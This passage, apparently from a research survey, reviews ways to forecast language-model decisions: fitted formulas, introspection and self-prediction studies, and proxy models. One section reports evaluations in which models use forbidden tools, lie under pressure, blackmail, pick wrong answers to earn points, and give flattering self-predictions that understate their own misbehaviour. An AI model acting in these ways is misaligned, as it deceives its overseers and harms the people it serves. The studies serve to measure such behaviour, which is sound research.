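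If the utilities acted as incentives, the model should have written better texts for the outcomes it preferred. Those texts won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so using the utilities to predict the winner would have been about as accurate as tossing a coin. Predictions were no more accurate when the gap in utility was larger or when reasoning was switched on for the essays.

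The models could write better or worse depending on the prompt, and the judges could detect the difference. Adding a plea for maximum effort to the prompt produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so in 61.2%. Text written when winning would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of its comparisons with text written with no sponsor.

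The utilities did describe the models' choices about which outcome is better, but they failed when extended to a task in which the outcome is only a reward. Some other extensions work better. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences were reflected in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice about where to donate is still close to a choice between the things the model ranked.

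A model's ratings can also fail to match its choices about the same outcomes. Marks and Vollberg asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. When the models rated each sum separately, eight of the nine gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses. This difference largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles, and formulas based on the ratings did not reliably explain those choices better than formulas based only on the sums of money.

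In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 15 standard tests of preferences from economics and psychology. They also had the models play three games in which each player's interests conflict with the group's, such as one about sharing a common resource. Preferences fitted to the tests did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games, but a formula fitted to one game retained some predictive value in the others.

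One reason is that a move in a game depends on more than preferences. A model might cooperate because its choices favor the other player's interests, because it predicts cooperation in return, or because it has misjudged the other player. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated how much weight the model gives to its own payoff, the others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how far ahead it plans, how consistently it picks the best move and how often it just repeats its last one. Tests that present one trade-off at a time give little information about planning, consistency or repetition.

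A predictor should therefore collect past choices in the same form as the decision to be forecast. For example, a few hundred of a support agent's refund decisions are likely to be more useful for forecasting its next one than thousands of its answers about whether fairness matters more than profit. If the available choices are of a different kind, the predictor also needs at least a small sample of the real decisions to check that the formula still works for them.

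### Position, popularity and other surface cues

The attributes in a choice formula needn't be good reasons for the choice. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked each model for the underlying figures, such as each river's length. The models often chose an answer that contradicted their own figures, even though following the figures would have been more accurate.

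Lehmann and colleagues then tried to predict the answers without using the models' own figures. They fitted a logistic regression with two yes-or-no inputs: whether the first item was more popular, judged by page views, and whether its name was more closely associated with words like "longest", judged by a standard set of word associations. The intercept could capture any preference for the first or second position. For the smallest models, the regression predicted the answers better than the models' own figures. For larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, the figures predicted better, though the regression remained competitive.

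Position was the strongest of these cues. The small model Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. To separate the cues, Lehmann and colleagues built a set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the others. Ordinary data can't separate them because famous mountains tend to be tall, so choosing by fame gives many of the same answers as choosing by height.

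Such cues are easy to include in a formula, since the predictor can read the position from the prompt and look up the popularity. But when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the choices of models of every size followed their figures more consistently. A formula that relies on position and popularity could therefore lose accuracy when a firm switches to a larger model or turns on reasoning, even if the questions stay the same.

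### Replacing a population of agents

Fitted models save the most computation when a predictor needs many decisions. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 17 agents moving around a circle. At each step, a separate call to a language model chose whether each agent should move forward, stay or move back, based on a description of where the others were relative to it. A run of 100 steps took 1,700 calls. The calls had no memory of earlier steps, so each choice depended only on the description and on chance. That should make the simulation a good case for a fitted model.

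Ezaki and colleagues built a predictor for GPT-5.4 mini, for the version of the simulation that described the positions with six summary numbers. It represented each arrangement of agents with 15 numbers, including measures of how tightly the agents clustered and how evenly they split into two opposite groups. To predict the choice in a new arrangement, it averaged the language model's recorded choices in similar arrangements, giving more weight to the closest matches.

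The substitute worked well on arrangements the researchers had designed, including ones they had not used to fit it. They then took single arrangements from real runs and showed them to the language model again, which they called a replay. In some of these arrangements the language model always moved, but the substitute gave it a 4% to 24% chance of staying.

The error came from confusing two situations. The language model mostly stayed where it was when the other agents formed two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, but it moved when one group was even slightly larger. Averaging over similar arrangements tends to blur this sharp boundary. Ezaki and colleagues reduced the error by using two predictors, one for almost perfectly balanced arrangements and one for the rest. The second averaged over the six most similar cases instead of the original 32. On a set of states in which the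 language model never stayed, the average predicted chance of staying fell from 13% to 3%.

They then froze the new version and compared it with 44 new runs of the language model. Its error was 5.7 percentage points smaller than the old version's for the share of agents that moved, and 0.013 smaller for how closely the agents ended up aligned, on a scale from 0 to 1. Not every result improved. Testing on complete runs matters because the substitute's choices determine the next arrangement, so a small error can lead it into states that the real agents would never reach.

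Ezaki and colleagues also built substitutes for two versions of the simulation that described the positions with a histogram. Both substitutes predicted the designed arrangements well, but the researchers did not go on to test them on new runs. In one version, similar arrangements often produced different choices, and only 5.3% of the 1,430 states checked had adequate support in the fitting data.

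The 44 test runs took 55,600 calls, about as many as 33 full simulations with 17 agents. Since a single simulation takes only 1,700 calls, a substitute of this kind is worthwhile only for someone who plans to run hundreds of simulations and can accept some error in each.

### How fitted models fail

A formula has no weight for an attribute that never varied in the record. Suppose a firm fits a formula to refund decisions using the item's price and the customer's history, and then a complaint mentions that the product caught fire. The formula treats it like any other complaint with the same price and customer history. A record of Newcomb's problems with the standard prizes would likewise be no help in predicting how models choose in the $1,001 variant. When forecasts go wrong in cases that share some feature but stay accurate elsewhere, it is a sign that the formula is missing an attribute.

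New details don't always matter. When Freedman and Toni replaced the durability of a drug with the symmetry of its packaging, models named the symmetry as decisive in only about 0.3% of cases, and it was rarely decisive in the fitted formula either. The predictor can test whether a new detail matters with a small experiment that changes only that detail.

Rewording can change the choice even when the options are identical. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested a practical purchase. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred equal splits when dividing money, but removing the social context from the task shifted their choices toward maximizing the payoff. A formula fitted under one framing would have the wrong weights for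 the other.

The layout of a prompt can also affect a model's choices. Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini the same six numbers in different formats and measured the share of choices that would have to move to another option for one set of results to match another. Putting the numbers in a table gave an average share of 14.5%, although more than half of the arrangements showed no change. Adding irrelevant text gave a share of 41.4%, and running the same prompts twice gave 6.9%. Someone fitting a predictor can test for this problem by leaving one wording or format out of the fitting entirely. If the predictor is much less accurate on the omitted version than on new cases in the familiar ones, it depends on the wording or format.

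A provider can also update the model without changing its name. Ezaki and colleagues collected Claude data in both July and September 2026, and they note that the model may have changed in between even though its name didn't. After an update, forecasts can fail on prompts where they used to be right, which distinguishes this failure from those caused by a new attribute or wording. The best precaution is to keep a fixed set of old prompts, rerun them regularly and compare the results with the usual variation between repeats. Another company's model requires a new formula. In the same simulation, the six summary numbers led every GPT population to line up at the stronger of two settings, but no Claude population did. With histograms, the results were reversed.

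Rare behavior is hard to predict because the record contains few examples of it. The support agent that denies 2% of refunds would produce about 20 denials in 1,000 decisions, a small sample for estimating the weights of several attributes. If a model does something once in 1,000 decisions on average, a record of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no example. It takes about 3,000 decisions to reduce that chance to 5%. High accuracy doesn't show that a formula can predict such behavior, because a formula that never predicts it is right 99.9% of the time.

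With only a few examples, some attribute may be present every time the behavior occurs and absent every time it doesn't. The best-fitting weight for that attribute is then infinite, and the software either reports an enormous number or fails to settle on one. Very large weights, or weights that change greatly when the predictor drops a few cases, are a sign of too little data. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimate finite but adds no information about the behavior. The predictor can collect more examples by testing the model in situations where the behavior is more likely, but must then correct the intercept, or the formula will overestimate how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

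## Asking the model what it would do

Fitting a formula requires a record of the target model's choices. Without such a record, a predictor can describe a situation to the model and ask what it would do. This can take just one short query, and the situation can be new. But the model was trained on a lot of text about how AI assistants behave, so it can give a plausible answer based on that text that is unrelated to its own tendencies.

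### Ways of asking

To ask about a single prompt, the predictor puts the prompt inside a hypothetical question, such as "Suppose you were asked the following. Would you choose the option that favors the customer?" The question should be about a feature of the response. If it asks for the whole response, the model can ignore the hypothetical framing and answer the prompt, which is a full simulation.

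Blandfort and Pawar describe a type of situation to the model and ask "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take a certain action. The model replies with a percentage. They also use forced comparisons, where they describe two situations and ask the model in which one it is more likely to take the action. The answers to many comparisons rank the situations but don't give a rate for any of them.

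The predictor can also ask the target model the same questions about AI assistants in general. If the answers to questions about "capable AI agents in general" predict the model's decisions as well as the answers to questions about "you", then the model's answers about itself contain no useful information specific to it.

With any form of question, the predictor can show the model a short description of the situation, its own measured rates in other situations, or the exact prompts on which it will be tested.

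### Answering without working it through

Self-prediction saves computation only if the model answers without first working through the problem. Suppose the support agent writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it decides on a refund. If it writes a similar 3,000 tokens before predicting its decision, it has already made the decision, and the prediction has used as much computation as a full simulation. If it has to reply at once with one word, it only needs to read the complaint and generate a token or two. Self-prediction saves almost nothing for an agent that normally decides at once, because a query of the same length would produce the decision itself.

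Another reason researchers who study self-knowledge forbid reasoning is that a model that drafts a decision and then reports on the draft is using information anyone else could read. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same amount of compute or less. They had four models write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same instruction and sentence, and neither group did better than chance.

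### Training models to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) started much of the later debate with *Looking Inward*, first released in October 2024. They recorded how several models responded to tasks such as continuing a list of animals or choosing between two business decisions. They then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 hypothetical questions about its own answers, such as what the second character of the answer would be, or whether the model would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to answer without reasoning. They used six data sets for training and six others for testing.

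Before this training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training raised its accuracy to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same number of facts about the same target:

| Target model | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

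Llama and GPT-4o had both learned to predict Llama from examples of its behavior. If they had relied only on those examples, Llama should have had no consistent advantage. Yet each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Greater ability can't explain why Llama did better at predicting itself, because GPT-4o was more capable. More data didn't close the gap either. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to facts about itself, meaning information that other models cannot get from its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this the privileged access hypothesis.

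Two further experiments support this claim. In the first, the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained Llama also predicted how often it would give other answers. On the animal lists, its predictions differed from its real frequencies by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o trained on the same facts and 23.0 for Llama before training. In the second, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any new questions about itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

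Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself internally. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the trained models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Predicting a decision at the end of a long reasoning trace is probably more like predicting that name than predicting the second letter of "Fuji".

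### Privileged access or similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and in what they learn easily. A model is most similar to itself, so it could predict its own behavior best without any special access. To rule this out, the model has to predict its own behavior better than a very similar model can.

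Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including copies of one model trained from different random starting points. They gave each model pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and measured how much more probable the model made one sentence than the other. They also asked each model which sentence was better. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of another copy.

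The models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than those of a twin or another model in the same family, and only slightly better than those of unrelated models. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included random sequences of words, where there was no correct answer to make the models agree.

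Song and colleagues identify a control that the study by Binder and colleagues lacked. They don't refute that study, because its models also did poorly before training, and Song and colleagues trained none of theirs. The experiment with changed behavior doesn't replace the missing control, because a model remains most similar to itself after its behavior changes. If the model predicts its answers by partly processing the prompt as usual, its predictions will change along with its answers.

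For someone who only wants a forecast, a model that predicts itself well through similarity is as useful as one with privileged access. But if similarity is enough, a close relative of the target model would predict it just as well, and the forecaster doesn't need to query the target.

Later tests of privileged access have had mixed results. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behavior. In one case from their data, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Training improved these predictions considerably. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained to predict each other's behavior, each did as well as the target model trained on the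 same data. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own earlier answers were more useful for prediction than explanations by other models.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can report on its internal state. Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable. Noticing a currently active concept is also a different task from predicting a choice.

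### Introspect-Bench and reasoned verdicts

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested self-prediction without fine-tuning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. The table shows the range of scores across ten models.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Name a particular word in the answer it would give | 38.2% | 60.4% |
| Predict its verdict on an ethical dilemma after reasoning | 54.1% | 70.3% |
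| Recognize which version of a prompt produced a text | 36.3% | 60.7% |
| Give clues from which a fresh copy can guess a secret word | 91.0% | 99.2% |

Only the first two tasks are forecasts. In the prompt-recognition task, the model works backward from an output to its cause. The clue task was so easy that the models scored nearly the same.

Naphade and colleagues also had the models predict one another. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). A separate row of the results, labeled "Self Introspection", appears to average the models' scores on themselves. It is higher than the ten models' average score for word prediction (54.6% against 52.3%) and for verdicts (68.7% against 62.4%), but lower for the other two tasks. If that reading is right, the advantage is specific to forecasting. The objection about similarity also applies to this advantage,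 more strongly than in the study by Binder and colleagues, because the other models had not been trained on any facts about the target.

The most useful test for a predictor concerns decisions that follow a reasoning trace. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas with two possible actions each and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They obtained three sets of probabilities from GPT 5.2 for each dilemma:

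- its verdict, averaged over ten runs in which it reasoned step by step;
- its forecast of that verdict, made without reasoning, after a prompt that told it to predict how its "future self" would conclude;
- its gut answer, given when it had to judge the dilemma at once.

They then compared the forecast and the gut answer with the reasoned verdict. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss that results from using one set of probabilities when another is correct:

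KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Suppose the reasoned verdict gives action A a probability of 80%. A gut answer of 50% has a divergence of 0.19 from that verdict, and a forecast of 70% has a divergence of 0.03. GPT 5.2's forecasts had a much lower average divergence than its gut answers, so the model could partly predict its verdict without doing the reasoning first.

However, the model in this test only writes down probabilities and does not act. The instruction to imagine a future verdict might also work only by making the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that the forecasting prompt spread Qwen3-32B's attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this produces a broader analysis. If so, the prompt improves the quick answer without giving the model any special insight into its future reasoning. The prompt would help a predictor either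 way, but under this explanation a similar prompt should also work on another model.

### Rates across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar tested how well models predict the rates of their own behavior, and got much worse results. They used six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models of mid-2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, which made twelve model settings in all. Their nine evaluations cover behavior from exam performance to blackmail. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates for four of their methods.

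| Behavior | Asked about itself, from a description | Asked about itself, shown the test items | Asked about AI in general, shown the test items | Other models' average behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
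| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's booking policy | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
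| Average over models and evaluations | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

A model's statement about itself was nearly useless when it was based only on a description. The answers were stable when Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions, so noise is not the cause. Every model denied that it would use the forbidden tools in any situation. Survey techniques that let a respondent admit something indirectly did not help.

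Showing the model each test item and averaging its predictions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking the same question about AI in general did at least as well, so the improvement came from reading the items. Several other controls support this. The average of other models' answers about themselves correlated with the target model's behavior at 0.35, higher than the target's own answers did. Much of that advantage probably comes from averaging, because a single model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with the behavior of other models. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, also predicted the target's behavior better than the target did (0.28 against 0.19) when both saw the target's measured rates in other situations.

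The most accurate method, the average of other models' measured rates, never consults the target. It works because models find many of the same exam subjects hard and give in to pressure in many of the same places. To estimate how much of a model's behavior this average cannot explain, Blandfort and Pawar use

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the target's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.72 and c is 0.9, the share is 36%. It was only about 4% for exam performance and 10% for picking the wrong answer for points, which leaves a model with almost nothing to know about itself. For breaking the airline's policy it was about 97%. There the other models' average was no help, so self-knowledge could have been valuable, but self-predictions still reached only 0.11. (That evaluation involves long conversations, and the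 model saw only how each one starts.)

The self-predictions contained a little information that the average lacked. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the average, predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with behavior. Predictions based on a description had a correlation of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Flattering answers

Asking about "you" mainly changes how often the model predicts bad behavior. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description estimated rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. For exam performance, where a high rate is good, models gave higher estimates for themselves.

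Making the question more explicit can worsen the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar explained that a test measured whether the model would pick a wrong answer to earn points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average estimate for itself fell from 75% to 0%.

Asking about AI in general removes much of this bias, but the individual estimates are no more accurate. Their average error was 27 percentage points, compared with 25 when models were asked about themselves. For picking wrong answers to earn points, the estimates for AI in general were 31 percentage points too high, while the models' estimates for themselves were only 2 too low on average. A predictor should therefore not treat a model's answer about AI in general as a corrected version of its answer about itself.

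Frontier models were not detectably better at any of this. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for their self-reports was 0.02 higher than for those of the smaller models, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 0.17) does not rule out a modest improvement. Reasoning improved predictions from the exact items for two of the three frontier models, but it also improved their answers about AI in general.

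### The number of calls

The fifteen methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table shows the amounts given by Blandfort and Pawar's formulas for one of their tests, which measures how often a model gives up correct answers in 23 exam subjects. These amounts are based on ten repetitions of each question about a subject and, for the methods that use past rates, one such question per subject. The correlations are averages over all the evaluations.

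| Method | Correlation | Calls to the target | Calls to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' average behavior | 0.53 | 0 | 0 once measured |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the items | 0.35 | 0 | 460 per model |
| Analyst reads the target's past rates as a list | 0.30 | 0 | 230 |
| Analyst sees the past rates as worked examples | 0.28 | 0 | 230 |
| AI in general, shown the items | 0.28 | 460 | 0 |
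| Itself, shown the items | 0.24 | 460 | 0 |
| Comparison of two situations, from descriptions | 0.22 | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison of two situations, shown the items | 0.22 | 115 | 0 |
| Itself, shown its own past rates | 0.19 | 230 | 0 |
| AI in general, from a description | 0.16 | 230 | 0 |
| Running the target on invented scenarios | 0.14 | 1,150 to 5,750 | 1,173 |
| The same, with scenarios modeled on the items | 0.11 | 1,150 to 5,750 | 1,173 |
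| Other models' answers about themselves, from a description | 0.10 | 0 | 230 per model |
| Which of two values it would put first | 0.09 | up to 230 | 0 |
| Itself, from a description | 0.04 | 230 | 0 |

Invented scenarios take the most computation because another model has to write them and grade the results, and the target has to play out conversations of up to five turns. They usually predicted the results of the real test poorly, except in the evaluation on blackmail and similar acts, where they reached 0.56 and beat every other method.

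The other requirements depend on what the predictor already has. Averaging other models' behavior requires no new calls if someone has already run those models on the same situations. The analyst needs measured rates for the target model.

Measuring the 23 subjects directly would have taken at most 920 short calls, two for each of 460 questions. Asking the model to predict its own behavior on every question saves at most half of those calls and gives a much worse result. Asking saves more calls on long tasks. In the airline evaluation, running the seven test tasks could take up to 2,240 calls (eight conversations per task, each with up to 40 agent steps), while asking ten questions about each task takes 70. However, the models' answers about these tasks had almost no value.

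### One prompt or many situations

Introspect-Bench and Blandfort and Pawar's study seem to disagree about whether models can predict themselves, mostly because they asked models to predict different things. In Introspect-Bench, Naphade and colleagues asked models to predict a single response to a prompt they were shown, while Blandfort and Pawar asked them to predict how a rate varies from one kind of situation to another.

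Blandfort and Pawar tested the difference by training four models with Binder and colleagues' method. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its responses to single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation for their self-reported rates changed little, from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. So a model can learn to predict its next answer without learning how it tends to behave.

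They suggest this is because the information that determines a model's response is already forming in its activations as it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach the model to report that information. A rate over many situations emerges only when the model runs many times, so it is not present in any one pass through the network. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the failure of models to predict long stories.

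The difference in targets doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Blandfort and Pawar's models also predicted their behavior on single test items, before the researchers averaged the predictions into a rate, and they still had almost no advantage over other models. Naphade and colleagues deliberately chose open-ended tasks on which models give different answers, which makes any self-knowledge easier to detect. For ordinary decisions by a model that hasn't been trained to predict itself, asking that model rather than another probably helps only a little, even when it sees the exact prompt.

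### The fixed-point problem

Training a model to predict itself can also change the behavior it is meant to predict. If researchers record the behavior of a model, M₀, and fine-tune it on that record, the resulting model, M₁, has learned facts about M₀ but may behave differently from it. They could instead train M₀ on a record of M₁'s behavior, but the resulting model, M₂, may differ again. The process succeeds only if it reaches a fixed point, where a model trained on a record of behavior still behaves as the record describes.

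Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of this with four models, training them to predict how far their tendency to say "yes" affected their answers to questions about various kinds of behavior. Gemma 4 31B's tendency changed by only 5 percentage points on average, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with its old behavior and 0.95 with its new behavior. Qwen2.5 72B's tendency changed by 12 points, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the training record but only 0.85 with its new behavior. Scoring Qwen against the training record would therefore have overestimated how well it predicted its new behavior.

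Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. After Llama was trained on its own rates, the correlation between its self-reports on demographic bias and its actual behavior rose by 0.22. The correlation between other models' average behavior and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more like them. Only the remaining 0.09 can count as a gain in self-knowledge. The models made no consistent gains on other evaluations.

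In their comparison, Binder and colleagues handled the shift by training the other model on the behavior of the already trained target. Their experiment with changed behavior suggests that the problem is milder for single prompts, since GPT-4o's predictions partly followed its new answers without further training.

A predictor who has the weights can avoid the fixed-point problem by training a copy and leaving the original in use. The original's behavior doesn't change, so the record stays accurate. But the copy is a separate model predicting the original's decisions, and it has to be judged against other models that could do the same job.

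## Using another model as the predictor

A model other than the target can help with a forecast in two ways. A proxy model answers the question in the target's place, and its answer serves as the forecast. An analyst model reads evidence about the target, such as its earlier answers and explanations, and forecasts what the target will decide. For example, a firm that wants to forecast whether its AI support agent will grant a refund could give the customer's complaint to a proxy and see whether the proxy grants it. The firm could instead give an analyst the complaint along with the agent's decisions on similar complaints, and ask what the agent would do.

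A proxy's forecast is wrong whenever its own decision differs from the target's. An analyst can forecast a decision it would not make itself. However, it needs evidence about the target and can misinterpret that evidence.

### Candidates for a proxy

A compressed copy stores the target's weights with fewer bits per number, often 4 instead of 16. The copy stays close to the original. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that compression has an effect comparable to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.03 between the two models' next-token probabilities. Compression saves memory and computing time, but it gives outsiders no new access, because making the copy requires the original weights and anyone who has those can usually run the target itself.

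An outsider is more likely to use a smaller model from the target's family, which the same company often sells at a lower price. Another option is an older model, which someone may already have run on the cases of interest. Neither needs any preparation, but the outsider has to find out how often the chosen model's answers match the target's.

One can also train a model to imitate the target, using a record of the target's behavior, but this can take a lot of data. To train models to predict how edits to a prompt would change Qwen3-8B's behavior, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out about 28,000 small investigations of that behavior, for about $26,000 in fees. The trained 8-billion-parameter models then did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the target and read its response and the proposed edit. They did slightly better than Opus 4.8 on a broader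 set of cases that included some with vague causes. At that price, training a specialized predictor makes sense only for someone who needs many forecasts or can't send the data to a stronger model.

### How often models give the same answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

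When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. On the larger leaderboard, a shared base architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. According to the regression for the smaller leaderboard, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong.

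A model's family is only a rough guide to how well it will work as a proxy. Two closely related models, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Testing several candidates on questions that the target has already answered is safer and takes no further runs of the target.

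To see what agreement on errors implies for a forecast, it helps to combine it with how often the models err. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, split the agreement on wrong answers into two factors. Of the questions that at least one model gets wrong, J is the share that both get wrong. E is the share of those joint failures in which their wrong answers match. If W is the share of questions on which at least one model is wrong, then

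overall agreement = 1 − W × (1 − J × E).

Suppose the target and the proxy are each wrong on 20 questions out of 100, and both are wrong on 12 of them. Then W is 28%, J is 12/28, or 43%, and with E at 60% the models agree on 79% of all questions. The proxy predicts 90% of the target's correct answers but only about 7 of its 20 wrong ones, or 36%. It is therefore much less useful than the 79% agreement would suggest to someone who mainly wants to know when the target will go wrong.

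Agreement is also lower on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, taking each model's most common answer over repeated runs. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models agreed on 48% to 63% of the questions. When the models shared a wrong answer, they usually gave it consistently, so a proxy's confidence did not reliably flag shared mistakes, though there were only about a dozen such answers.

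Models' errors are more alike on numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 with measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Unlike in the leaderboard results, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. In the main test, averaging all 15 models did not reduce their shared bias at all, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9. This shared bias helps in forecasting a sixteenth model's answers, because the other models' errors show roughly where its own will fall.

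Models can agree even on the many decisions that have no right answer. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fit 30 job descriptions. The differences between each model's ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65 across models. They then simulated a market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently.

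Tieman and Markou offer a way to find similar models without running them on the questions of interest. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller a compression program could make two models' responses when it processed them together instead of separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined, the distance is

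NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Tieman and Markou then subtracted the part of this distance that remained when they shuffled the characters, since it reflects only length and character frequencies. Pairs of models that were further apart on the adjusted measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. The average partial correlation was −0.22, after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. Similarity of meaning predicted shared errors weakly or not at all after controlling only for accuracy. Tieman and Markou wanted to find models that fail independently, but the same measure could be used to find a proxy that tends to make the same errors as the target. Because the correlation is modest, the measure can shorten a list of candidates but can't replace comparing them directly with the target.

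### Estimating an average from a proxy

A proxy that is often wrong about single decisions can still help to estimate how often the target makes them. The predictor runs the proxy on every case and the target on a random sample, then uses the sample to correct the proxy's average:

estimated rate = proxy's rate over all cases + average difference (target − proxy) in the sample.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 complaints and the proxy grants a refund in 60% of them. The firm runs the target on 100 of the complaints. In 15, the proxy grants a refund and the target doesn't, and in 5 the reverse happens. The average difference between target and proxy is (5 − 15)/100, or −10 percentage points, so the firm estimates that the target would grant refunds in 50% of all the complaints. The proxy was wrong on 20% of the sampled decisions, but the estimate has a standard error of only 4.4 points.

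The average is easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel and the sample shows the size of the errors that remain. Neither helps with a single complaint, because the predictor's output doesn't show whether that complaint is one of the 20%.
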